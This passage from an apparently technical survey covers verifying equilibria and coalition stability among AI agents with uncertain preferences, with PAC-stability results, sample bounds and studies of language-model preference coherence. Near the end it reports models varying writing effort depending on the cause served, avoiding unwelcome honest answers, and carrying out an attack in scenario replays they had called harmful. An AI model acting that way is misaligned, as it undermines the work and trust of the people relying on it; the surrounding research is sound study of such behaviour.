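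The order of quantifiers in their paper changes between the definition of the robust problem and the proofs. The definition tests a formula separately for each choice of probabilities, so a coalition could use a different strategy each time. The proofs fix one strategy and test it against all the probabilities, which gives a stronger guarantee when the formula says a coalition can achieve something, but a weaker one when it says the coalition cannot. For example, Berthon and colleagues suggest requiring that an attacker has no strategy that gains unauthorised access with probability 0.2 or more. Under the order in the proofs, this rules out only a single attack that reaches 0.2 for every choice of probabilities. Some attack might still reach 0.2 at the true probabilities, so a defender should require every attack to stay below 0.2 for every choice.

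### What would change for preferences

The methods of He and Parker and of Berthon and colleagues allow for uncertain transition probabilities but take the agents' goals as given. To treat preferences the same way, a verifier would need a set of possible payoffs or rankings for each agent, and each agent would have to keep the same preference throughout play. The verifier would also have to work out how an agent behaves under each possible preference. It can use the worst-case transition probabilities directly, but a change in an agent's preferences affects the result only through what that agent then chooses to do.

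One way to model A's uncertainty about B's preference is to add an opening move in which nature picks the preference and shows it only to B. A then sees only part of the state, so the check has the computational difficulties of partial observation. The verifier would still have to choose whether the guarantee must hold in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium, and would need a joint witness if several coalitions have goals.

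### Known objectives with unknown weights

The problem becomes easier if the verifier knows what B cares about and is unsure only how B weighs its objectives. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) represents a preference as a list of weights on known objectives. A central learner first directs all the agents, regardless of their preferences, towards situations where its model of the system is least certain. A user then supplies weights for every agent, and the program computes an equilibrium from the learned model without collecting more data.

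Suppose each episode has *H* steps and the system has *S* states and *A* combinations of actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first phase needs about

*H*⁴*S*²*A*/ε²

episodes. With high probability, every equilibrium that the program then returns is accurate to within ε, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by deviating in the real system. This holds for all weights at once, including weights that the user chooses after seeing the data. If the estimate for each objective is off by at most some amount, any weighted average of the estimates is off by no more than that, so one set of data can serve every preference. The number *A* grows quickly, however. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations.

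Lin and colleagues tested the method in four environments with two agents each. In one, the agents negotiate by repeatedly making low, medium or high demands, and care about both material gain and cooperation. Averaged over the test weights, the largest gain either agent could find by deviating was 5.8, compared with 18.5 to 20.6 for the other methods. For the least favourable weights, it was still 16.2.

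The method gives the weaker guarantee, that for every preference there is a profile, so a verifier who does not know B's weights would not know which profile to ask for. The same set-up can also be used to test the stronger guarantee, that one profile works for every preference. For a fixed profile, B's gain from any deviation is a weighted average of its gains on the separate objectives, so it is largest at one end of the range of weights. If B puts between 30% and 60% of its weight on material gain, the verifier can test the profile at 30% and at 60%. If B cannot gain by deviating at either end, it cannot gain anywhere in between. This test does not cover claims about every equilibrium, because weights in the middle of the range may allow equilibria that neither end allows.

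Lin and colleagues define a Pareto-Nash equilibrium as a profile in which no agent can change its own strategy to do better on one objective without doing worse on another. They show that a profile is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is an ordinary equilibrium for some positive weights on the agents' objectives. A property that holds in every Pareto-Nash equilibrium therefore holds in every ordinary equilibrium, whatever positive weights the agents have.

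*Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2022) uses a related idea to check a system whose behaviour is fixed in advance. The environment has several objectives, and the verifier considers every behaviour that is Pareto-optimal for them, so it need not assume a particular trade-off. The check is co-NP-complete for parity objectives. Both approaches can miss an agent that gives an objective no weight, since such an agent may pass up an improvement in that objective even when it would not worsen the others. They also need a complete list of objectives, and training may have given an agent one that is not on the list.

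### When the set is too wide

Each preference added to the feasible set is another case in which a guarantee could fail. He and Parker saw the same effect with probability intervals. As they widened the intervals, the values the program could guarantee got worse, especially in larger models, where bad transitions can add up over longer paths.

If the feasible set allows B to be completely indifferent, a robust guarantee is no easier to obtain than a guarantee against all behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with indifference, so the guarantee has to hold whatever B does. More observations of equilibrium play will not remove indifference from the set, because it fits any equilibrium.

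Changing the rules can sometimes help. If A and B were playing an equilibrium in their thousand honest exchanges, each values a successful exchange at least as much as sole access. If the owners now introduce a fine for dishonesty and B minds paying it at all, B strictly prefers honesty when A is honest, even if B is otherwise indifferent between the four results. The same reasoning applies to A, so the honest exchange is an equilibrium for every preference that fits the data.

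That equilibrium may not be the only one. The data do not limit how strongly each agent prefers "neither has access" to being the only one exposed. If both would pay the fine to avoid being the only one exposed, sending two false passwords is also an equilibrium. The thousand exchanges took place without a fine, so they give no evidence that B minds paying one. If the verifier allows for a B that is indifferent to the results and to the fine, nothing deters that B from cheating, and the guarantee fails. A robust check gives such a B as much influence as any other member of the set, even though it may be very unlikely.

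## Guarantees that hold with high probability

A statistical guarantee, unlike a robust one, allows a small, stated chance of failure. For example, an owner might accept a fine that deters B with 99% probability, even though the data cannot rule out the possibility that B ignores fines.

A verifier sometimes cannot be certain that an agreement is in the core, because it would have to know what every coalition of agents could achieve by itself. A group of *n* agents can form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, which is over a billion for 30 agents. In *Learning Cooperative Games*, Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015) give the example of a department head who wants to divide bonuses so that no group of employees could earn more on its own. They argue that the lack of information about what each group could achieve, much more than the computing time, keeps such solutions from wider use.

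### Stability against most coalitions

Balcan and colleagues study games with transferable payoffs, where a coalition *S* can earn a total *v*(*S*) and its members can divide the money as they like. Suppose an agreement pays *x*ᵢ to each agent *i*, and write *x*(*S*) for the total it pays to the members of *S*. The agreement is in the core if it shares out exactly what all the agents earn together and *x*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*S*) for every coalition. Balcan and colleagues relax "every" to "most". Let *D* be a probability distribution over coalitions. An agreement is ε-probably stable if

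Pr[*x*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*S*)] ≥ 1 − ε, when *S* comes from *D*.

The verifier does not know *D* or *v* and sees only a sample of coalitions drawn independently from *D*, with the value of each. A method makes the game PAC-stable (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if it finds an ε-probably stable agreement with probability at least 1 − δ. The number δ allows for an unlucky sample, and ε allows for some coalitions that would still rather leave.

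The method is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

minimise *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ, subject to *x*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*S*) for each sampled coalition *S*.

The resulting agreement never requires more than satisfying every coalition would, because the full problem has all these constraints and more. So if the core is not empty, the agents earn enough together to cover the agreement.

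The agreement also works for most coalitions outside the sample. It consists of only *n* numbers, so it is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. If it satisfies thousands of randomly drawn constraints, it probably satisfies nearly all the others that *D* would produce. The number of samples needed is polynomial in *n*, 1/ε and log(1/δ) for any game. Learning *v* itself can take exponentially many samples, because the value of one coalition may give no information about the value of another. The linear program avoids this problem by computing the agreement without learning *v*.

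### Agents that care whom they join

When AI agents cannot pay one another to stay in a group, they can be modeled as players in a hedonic game. Each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to, and a solution is a partition of the agents into separate groups. A coalition blocks the partition if every member strictly prefers it to its present group. The partition is PAC-stable if a coalition drawn from *D* blocks it with probability below ε, again with confidence 1 − δ.

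*A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (Jha and Zick, 2019) shows that the number of samples needs to grow only linearly with the number of agents. The proof measures how easily a partition could fit a sample by luck. It uses lists of coalitions in which, for every subset of the list, some partition is blocked by all the coalitions in that subset and no others on the list. The longer such a list can be, the more samples the verifier needs.

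In a hedonic game, the list can have at most *n* coalitions. For any coalition *S* on the list, there is a partition that every listed coalition except *S* blocks. Since *S* does not block it, some member *i* of *S* likes its present group at least as much as *S*. But *i* strictly prefers every other listed coalition it belongs to over its present group, so *S* is the one *i* likes least among the listed coalitions that contain it. Each listed coalition must therefore have a different agent that likes it least, and there are only *n* agents.

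Up to a constant factor, the verifier therefore needs

(1/ε) × (*n* log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

samples, provided it can find a consistent partition, meaning one that no sampled coalition blocks.

Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick (2019), in *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions*, found a case where this is possible even though nobody could learn the preferences. They assume that agents can form a group only if links in a network connect its members. Suppose one central agent has a link to each of 19 others. It can belong to 524,288 different coalitions, and its opinion of one says nothing about its opinion of the rest. Yet for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, their algorithm needs only

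(*n*/ε) ln(*n*/δ) = 400 × ln 2,000 ≈ 3,041

sampled coalitions. It works for any network without cycles. The algorithm picks one agent as the root and starts from the agents furthest away. For each agent, it looks for the best sampled coalition made up of that agent and others below it in the network, as long as the others like it at least as much as the coalitions already found for them. It then forms groups from the root down. It uses only the agents' rankings, and a version of it works when the verifier does not know the network.

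### When the sample cannot settle the question

In ordinary machine learning, some hypothesis always fits the data. Jha and Zick point out that this is not true here, because a partition may have to contain groups that never appeared in the sample. Igarashi and colleagues show that a single cycle in the network is enough to cause failure. Here is their counterexample for three agents, all linked to one another. The sample contains only pairs, each equally often, and shows that

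- agent 1 prefers {1, 2} to {1, 3};
- agent 2 prefers {2, 3} to {1, 2};
- agent 3 prefers {1, 3} to {2, 3}.

The sample does not show how the agents rank being alone or being all together. Two possibilities are:

| Each agent's ranking, best first | If someone is alone | If all three are together |
|---|---|---|
| alone, favourite pair, other pair, all three | no pair blocks | every pair blocks |
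| all three, favourite pair, other pair, alone | at least one pair blocks | no pair blocks |

Every partition of the three agents either leaves at least one alone or puts all three together. Whichever partition the verifier picks, a randomly drawn pair blocks it with probability at least 1/3 under one of the two rankings, and drawing the same pairs again would not help. Each ranking has a good partition, but no partition is good for both, just as no single plan worked for both formats in the merge example.

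Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023), in *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games*, turn this into a general condition. A class of games can be PAC-stable only if, for every sample, either one partition is consistent for all the games that fit the sample or none of those games has a consistent partition. Their results and earlier ones give the following picture, where "learnable" means learnable from a manageable sample:

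| How agents judge a coalition | Are preferences learnable? | Is a stable partition learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| by how many friends and enemies it contains | yes | yes |
| by the subgroups they most want to avoid | no | yes |
| freely, in a known network without cycles | no | yes |
| by its size | yes | no |
| by the sum or average of the members' values | yes | no |
| by its worst member | yes | not for every distribution |

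Learning preferences is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a stable partition. A verifier can predict preferences almost perfectly for the coalitions that *D* tends to produce and still have no information about the coalitions it needs for a stable partition.

### Coalitions are chosen, not drawn

PAC stability covers a coalition drawn from *D*, but agents will search for the coalition that pays them best. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 earn 7 together and nothing alone. The pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} can each earn 4, and {1, 3} can earn 6, but *D* produces only the first two pairs. If payments cannot be negative, the linear program assigns 4 to agent 2 and nothing to the others. Even if the agents share the remaining 3 equally, agents 1 and 3 get only 2 between them, but they could earn 6 by leaving together.

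This agreement passes the test with ε = 0, because neither of the pairs that *D* produces would leave. Paying 3, 1 and 3 would have satisfied every coalition. The agreement may also change which coalitions form, because it gives agents 1 and 3 a reason to work together even if they never have before.

Balcan and colleagues reply that past coalitions are a good guide to future ones. If every coalition in the sample had at most two members, the agreement is likely to hold against pairs. This argument is reasonable when habit or a fixed communication network determines who works with whom, but weak when agents can contact anyone and compare offers.

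Another response is to restrict *D* to bounded distributions, as Fioravanti and colleagues do. Under these distributions, no coalition is more than a fixed factor λ times as likely as any other. Every coalition then has some chance of appearing, which excludes the distributions used in the usual counterexamples. They prove that games in which agents judge a coalition by its worst member become PAC-stable under this restriction, provided there are no ties. But with 30 agents and λ = 1, each coalition has a chance of less than one in a billion, so a small ε can still allow many blocking coalitions.

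Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023), in *ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games*, count those coalitions directly. A partition is in the ε-fractional core if fewer than a fraction ε of all possible coalitions block it. Suppose each agent has a favourite group size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. For 100 such agents, an efficient algorithm can bring the fraction down to

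4/2^(100/4) = 1/2²³,

or about one in 8 million. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible coalitions, however, so this still allows about 10²³ of them to block, and agents that want to leave need to find only one.

For a second class, in which each agent either likes or does not like each of the others and prefers groups with a higher share of agents it likes, the fraction also shrinks as the number of agents grows. But with the constants in the proof, the guaranteed fraction falls below one half only at about 1.9 million agents. The results also depend on the distribution. If an adversary may choose *D*, there are games where agents care only about group size and every partition has a blocking probability of at least 1/128.

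The same paper notes that an agent in a fractional-core partition may prefer to be alone. One agent leaving is the simplest deviation, but it is only one of 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. In games with transferable payoffs, a verifier can add the most plausible deviations to the linear program, whether or not they appear in the sample. For 30 agents, covering each agent alone and every pair takes 465 constraints. The verifier has to find out what each of these coalitions could earn, but the protection against them does not depend on *D*.

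### Certifying strategies by running them

Random sampling is better suited to estimating how often a fixed strategy profile achieves its goals. Suppose the owners want each of five goals to come true with probability at least 0.95. They fix the agents' strategies, run the system many times from the start and record how often each goal comes true. They certify a goal only if its observed success rate is at least 0.96, which leaves a margin of 0.01.

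If a goal's true probability is below 0.95, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it passes by luck in *m* independent runs to e^(−2*m* × 0.01²). The chance that any of the five goals wrongly passes is at most the sum of the five separate chances, which is the union bound. To keep this total at or below 0.01, the owners need

5e^(−0.0002*m*) ≤ 0.01, so *m* ≥ ln(500)/0.0002 ≈ 31,000.

Adalat and colleagues use two-sided intervals, which can also show that a probability is too low and would need about 34,500 runs. The same runs can test all the goals, even though the results are then related. The number of runs grows slowly as goals are added, reaching about 42,600 for fifty goals by the one-sided calculation. Greater precision has a larger effect, since halving the margin to 0.005 would raise the number for five goals to about 124,000.

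The owners must fix the strategies before collecting these runs, and the system in use must behave like the one they tested. A success rate of 0.955 would not show whether the goal meets its requirement. The certificate also covers only agents that follow their strategies. It could show that the password exchange nearly always succeeds when A and B both cooperate, but not that A is safe from every way B might cheat, because each way of cheating would need its own runs.

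### Learning strategies for several goals

Adalat and colleagues combine this kind of certificate with a search for strategies. Each agent has its own temporal goal and a required probability, such as "collect an apple without getting hit, with probability at least 0.8". The agents do not know the system's transition probabilities and learn by trial and error. A small automaton tracks each agent's progress, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if its goal came true and 0 if it did not. Its average reward is then its probability of success. (If the requirement is an upper limit, the agent gets the reward when the event does not happen.)

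After training, the researchers run fresh episodes to estimate the success probabilities. To look for profitable deviations, they take each agent in turn, hold the other agents' strategies fixed, train that agent further and measure how much its success rate improves. They add up the improvements, and if the total exceeds 0.05, they train the original profile for longer.

They tested the approach on eight games, with five training runs per learning method. For each game, they selected the agent and learning method with the highest success rate, then measured that agent's success again:

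| Game | Agents | Required probability | Measured success | Total gain from deviations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, guarding a target | 2 | 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.000 |
| Pursuit, avoiding capture | 2 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Pursuit, reaching a target | 3 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.008 |
| Pursuit, avoiding capture | 3 | 0.8 | 0.969 | 0.002 |
| Coins, own colour first | 2 | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.044 |
| Stag hunt, sustained cooperation | 2 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
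| Harvest, an apple without getting hit | 4 | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.206 |
| Territory, first to claim | 2 | 0.25 | 0.923 | 0.031 |

Harvest, the only game with four agents, had the weakest result. The confidence interval for its success rate ran from 0.774 to 0.860, so the experiment did not establish that the rate was at least the required 0.8. The search also found deviations worth 0.206 in total, well above the tolerance.

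The small totals for the other games do not prove that those profiles are equilibria. A limited search can miss a good deviation, and a short test can mismeasure the deviations that the search finds. Adalat and colleagues calculate that with 32 paired episodes and two agents, the uncertainty in each improvement is about ±0.52, ten times the tolerance. By the same formula, reducing it to ±0.05 would take about 3,500 paired episodes. Even then, the test would cover only the deviations found by the search, which is limited to agents deviating alone.

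One agent's success can also limit another's. In the territory game, both agents want to make the first claim, so if one succeeds 92.3% of the time, the other can succeed at most 7.7% of the time. Adalat and colleagues therefore define a jointly satisfying equilibrium, in which every agent meets its required probability under the same profile. Like a joint witness, it uses one profile for all the goals, but it protects an agent only if the others keep to the equilibrium. Their method, however, aims to meet only one chosen agent's requirement.

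An equilibrium that satisfies every agent's requirement may not exist. In the two-agent capture game, the guard must catch the intruder with probability at least 0.3, but a separate calculation showed that it can secure a probability of only about 0.130 against the intruder's best play. In any profile where neither agent can gain more than 0.05 by deviating, the guard succeeds with probability at most about 0.180, so no amount of training could meet both agents' requirements.

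Learning alone could not have shown that no suitable equilibrium exists, because that requires ruling out every possible profile, and a learning algorithm examines only the ones it reaches. If it fails to find a suitable equilibrium, it may have settled on the wrong one or stopped too early. Adalat and colleagues prove that the Nash-Q algorithm converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions, but that equilibrium may still miss the required probabilities. In the experiments, Nash-Q finished only the stag hunt and timed out after 96 hours on the other seven games.

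### Coalitions of language models

The results on sampled coalitions assume that an agent always ranks the same coalitions the same way. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested how far this holds for language models. They used six agents built on 2024 models, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Each agent had scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to change groups, and one could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds.

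An episode succeeded if it ended in Nash stability, which requires only that no single agent prefers to move. This happened in 41.8% of episodes with a simple prompt, 58.4% when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step, and 73.2% when it led them through each group's skills and coordination costs.

Guo and colleagues also prove that a stable partition always exists under certain conditions. One condition is that an agent's margin of error must be less than half the smallest nonzero difference in value between any two coalitions for that agent. They report a smallest difference of about 0.08, so the error must be below about 0.04. The errors they measured were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the theorem does not apply to these models.

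They therefore give a second bound, based on how consistently an agent repeats its choices. It predicts stability in at least 35% of episodes, and the experiment found it in 73.2%. But one factor in the calculation, 0.90, came from the experiment itself. Using that factor's theoretical minimum instead lowers the bound to about 14%.

A more serious problem is that the reported groups are not stable under the paper's own formula, which gives each agent an equal share of its group's value after subtracting a coordination cost. With the published scores, the first GPT-4 agent gets about 0.573 alone, 0.185 with the first Claude agent and 0.182 with the other GPT-4 agent. The last two values differ by only about 0.003, so the theorem would allow an error of less than 0.002. Every agent does best alone by a wide margin, so the only stable partition under the formula has six groups of one, but the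 reported groups had 2.1 members on average.

The final stability check relied on the models' own answers about whether they would move. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents said they would stay, not how often they reached a stable partition under the formula. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistent choices matter more for stability than accurate ones, but their data cannot separate the two because consistency and accuracy rose together almost perfectly across the five conditions. Larger groups settled less often, with the rate falling from 82.3% for four agents to 57.2% for ten.

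## How much behaviour reveals about an agent's preferences

Guo and colleagues judged whether a group was stable by asking the models in it whether they would move. A verifier who wants to know agents' preferences can ask them this way or watch what they do. Inverse game theory uses the second approach, looking for payoffs that could explain the actions agents choose.

Even a single agent's actions fit many preferences. Suppose a delivery agent always sends parcels by rail when it could send them by road. If it acts on its preferences, it likes rail at least as much as road. Its choices do not show how strong the preference is, or how the agent would rank sending parcels by ship. They also fit an agent that has no preference and always picks the first option on its list. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018), in *Computational Rationalization*, point out that ruling out indifference may leave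 no preference that fits, because real agents make mistakes.

A single agent's optimal strategies are all equally good, so it does not matter which one the agent uses. A group of agents can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so an observer has to work out which one they are playing.

### The Stag Hunt

Two hunters simultaneously choose whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. In a standard version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

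Now suppose an observer who does not know the payoffs sees both hunt stag every day. Write *u*₁(stag, hare) for hunter 1's payoff when hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare. If the hunters are playing an equilibrium, then

*u*₁(stag, stag) ≥ *u*₁(hare, stag),

*u*₂(stag, stag) ≥ *u*₂(stag, hare).

These are the only constraints on eight unknown payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other payoff tables that satisfy them. Each cell below lists hunter 1's payoff first.

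| Hunters 1 and 2 choose | Standard version | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| stag, hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| hare, stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| hare, hare | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without random choices | both stag; both hare | both stag | both stag; one of each, either way round |

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether the hunters choose the same animal in every one of these equilibria. They do in the first two games but not in the third, and the verifier could not tell which game they are in by watching them hunt stag together, even over many days.

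Barbara and colleagues write out the inequalities for any two-player game with one round. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities with which the two agents choose their actions, and let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be their payoff tables. The feasible set contains every pair of tables for which

*x*ᵀ*U*₁*y* ≥ (*U*₁*y*)ᵢ − α, for each action *i* of agent 1,

*x*ᵀ*U*₂*y* ≥ (*x*ᵀ*U*₂)ⱼ − α, for each action *j* of agent 2.

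The left side is the payoff an agent expects from its current strategy. The right side is the payoff it would expect from switching to a single action, minus the margin α. If two agents have ten actions each, there are 20 inequalities and 200 unknown payoffs. For agents that act over many steps, Freihaut and Ramponi make the same comparison from every state and include future rewards.

An observer who misjudges which equilibrium the agents are playing can exclude their true preferences. Suppose the records cover a hundred days on which both hunters chose stag and a hundred on which both chose hare. An observer might treat all the days as one equilibrium in which each hunter independently picks stag half the time. A hunter would randomise like this only if both animals were equally good on average, so the observer would infer that

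½*u*₁(stag, stag) + ½*u*₁(stag, hare) = ½*u*₁(hare, stag) + ½*u*₁(hare, hare).

In the standard version, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3, so the observer would reject the correct payoffs. Splitting the records into two equilibria gives two correct inequalities for each hunter.

Waugh and colleagues avoid this mistake by letting the agents' choices depend on a shared signal, as drivers' choices depend on a traffic light. They assume that each agent's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as the time and distance of a route, with unknown weights *w*. An agent's regret is the most it could gain by changing its own choices. A prediction is acceptable only if its regret is no higher than that of the observed behaviour under every possible *w*. Many predictions usually meet this condition, so Waugh and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds the fewest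 further assumptions.

This method can predict behaviour without determining what the agents want. Waugh and colleagues prove that if the agents prefer lower regret, they like the predicted behaviour at least as much as their actual behaviour. But other behaviour could also pass the same test, and a guarantee checked only against the prediction may fail for it.

### How many observations it takes

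Barbara and colleagues ask how much data an observer needs to estimate the feasible set itself to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. An estimate is accurate to within ε if every payoff table in the true set has a match in the estimated set that differs by at most ε in any entry, and vice versa.

If the agents play an exact equilibrium, no fixed amount of data is always enough. In the password exchange, suppose B always sends its true password, and A has done so in all of the thousand exchanges on record. If A would never send a false password, a verifier can infer only that A values a completed exchange at least as much as sole access. If A sends a false one once in a million exchanges, it must value the two results equally, because in an exact equilibrium an agent randomises only between equally good actions. The feasible set then shrinks from a wide region to a thin slice. But even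 an agent that cheats at that rate has a 99.9% chance of being honest in a thousand exchanges, so the verifier cannot use the records to tell which case holds. A longer record would not solve the problem in general, because the rate of cheating could be lower still.

One solution is to assume that agents choose every action they use with at least some minimum probability π. Barbara and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the observer then needs at least

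log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π)) + (*n* + log(1/δ))/ε²

observations in the hardest case, where *n* is the number of actions. The first term is the cost of noticing rare actions. If π is 5% and δ is 1%, it comes to about 90. The second term is the cost of measuring how often the agents choose each action. This assumption would rule out the agent that cheats once in a million times, which is hard to justify when rare cheating is what the owner fears.

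The observer can instead allow a margin α above zero. An agent that cheats with probability π can then value honesty above cheating by as much as α/π. With α = 0.01 and π at one in a million, that limit is 10,000. Barbara and colleagues keep all payoffs between −1 and 1, so the limit has no effect and the two feasible sets become practically the same. However, a narrower margin requires more data, because no method can avoid a factor of 1/α in the amount needed.

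These results concern how accurately the observer can locate the edges of the feasible set. More data does not make the true set smaller.

### What mistakes reveal

Under some assumptions, an agent that makes mistakes reveals more than one that never does. In a quantal response equilibrium, agents choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones, and the costlier a mistake is, the rarer it is. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(η × expected payoff), where η measures how precisely the agent chooses. For any two actions *a* and *b*,

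ln(Pr(*a*)/Pr(*b*)) = η × (expected payoff of *a* − expected payoff of *b*).

If an agent chooses *a* three times as often as *b*, its expected payoff from *a* is higher by ln(3)/η, or about 1.1/η. The observer therefore learns how strong the preference is as well as its direction.

Entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to each agent's payoff, gives the same formula. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* to establish exactly when an observer can recover a unique set of payoffs. They study two agents with opposite interests and a known η, and assume that the payoff from each combination of actions is a weighted sum of *d* known features, whose weights the observer has to find.

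If the two agents have *m* and *n* actions, comparing each agent's other actions with its first gives *m* + *n* − 2 linear equations for the weights. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank *d*, meaning that *d* of the equations are independent. With ten actions each there are 18 equations, so the observer can recover at most 18 weights, whereas an unrestricted payoff table has 100 entries. The condition can also fail when there are few features. For example, an entry fee that is the same whatever the agents do cancels out of every comparison, so the observer can never learn its weight. When the weights are not unique, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set that fits.

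The quantal response formula leads to a different conclusion about A's thousand honest exchanges than the exact-equilibrium assumption does. Because A sent no false passwords in those exchanges, its rate of sending them is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If B is always honest, the formula then implies that A values a completed exchange at least 5.8/η more than sole access. This rules out an indifferent A, which would send a false password half the time.

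The observer can rule out indifference only because of the assumption about mistakes. If A cared about neither result but sent true passwords out of habit, it would produce the same thousand exchanges, and the formula would wrongly attribute a strong preference to it. The observer also needs to know η, because otherwise they can't distinguish a weak preference acted on precisely from a strong one acted on carelessly.

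Freihaut and Ramponi also propose entropy regularisation to make the equilibrium unique, so that the observer doesn't have to guess which one the agents are playing. This works when two agents have opposite interests, but a small amount of randomness is not enough in the Stag Hunt. With η = 5 and the standard payoffs, each hunter chooses stag about 99% of the time in one equilibrium and almost never in another.

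### Do language models have stable preferences?

All these methods assume that the agents have stable preferences while the observer collects data. Two studies of language models appear to disagree about this. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a game with penalties and found coherent preferences in only five of 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* used investment choices and found that models ranked their options consistently.

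| | Game with penalties | Investment choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1, 2 or 3, for that many points; in most versions, choosing 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, at a level from 0 to 10 | one of two investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk |
| Instruction | maximise points | choose the one you prefer |
| Models | eight, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 | twelve, all answering without reasoning first |
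| Main test | does the choice change significantly and substantially as the level rises, without ever reversing? | does the model prefer higher returns with lower risk, and avoid preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*? |
| Result | 5 of 48 passed, 17 showed a weak response and 26 showed none | all twelve preferred the clearly better investment; 86–100% of the rankings of three investments were consistent |

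The investment study also fitted a risk preference to each model, using the formula

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of risk) and β is the model's aversion to risk. The estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. This difference would change some decisions. Between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, the formula favours the safer investment only if β is above about 0.0057.

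Differences in the tasks explain part of the disagreement. In the penalty game the instructions set a goal, so a model that always chose 3 was following them. Claude Opus 4.1 never varied its choices in four of the six versions. Mikaelson and colleagues counted this as making no trade-off, but it also fits a stable preference for following instructions.

The rule against reversals was also strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe, but its result counted as weak because the change was not steady. Mikaelson and colleagues collected 50 answers at each level. If a model's true rate of choosing 3 is 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so chance alone can produce small reversals.

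The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference in results, because both studies tested GPT-4o. It passed the coherence test in only one of the six versions of the penalty game, although its choices changed significantly with the level in all six. In the investment task, it made no inconsistent rankings.

In the investment study, nine of the twelve models put at least 95% of their probability on one label when both options were the same investment. Adding a third option worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two. For the main tests, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and removed the effect of position. An agent in use normally sees its options in only one order, which could decide its choice when two options are close in value.

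Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, show how much a verdict on whether a model's preferences are coherent can depend on the test, even with the same data. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. When models compared the versions directly, they agreed with the intended order 97% of the time. A version's position in that order also helped to predict held-out choices. But a coherent model should also choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. Across all seven versions, this held in only 59.5% of cases on average, though one extra answer out of twenty for the worse version was enough to fail.

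Reasoning before answering raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score on this test from 25% to 58%, but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's from 80% to 71%. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Models also did worse on religion and personal freedom than on saving lives and species, so a verifier should not assume that preferences stable on one subject are stable on another.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear. More capable models were less likely to rank three options inconsistently. When the models chose between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and the rate of inconsistent rankings was −0.67, and it was still −0.60 after Wang and colleagues removed the models that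 strongly favoured one position. For professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, which was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues report that *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), a separate comparison of stated and revealed preferences, found only moderate internal coherence. The evidence as a whole suggests that many models have usable preferences between clearly different options, but that their choices between close options depend heavily on how the options are presented. Close choices matter for guarantees, as they did in the exchange with a fine.

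### From stated preferences to actions

Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly. The writing tasks and the judges do not explain this finding, because quality rose in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task when the researchers urged the models to make an effort, and judges preferred that writing about 77% of the time. When success would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse than when the prompt mentioned no cause, and judges preferred their work only 40.5% of the time. So the consequences of success could affect the models' work, but the models' rankings did not predict how.

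Rankings may be better at predicting what a model recommends or refuses. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and pattern of refusals, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a model often called an attack harmful when asked, yet carried it out in replays of the scenario.

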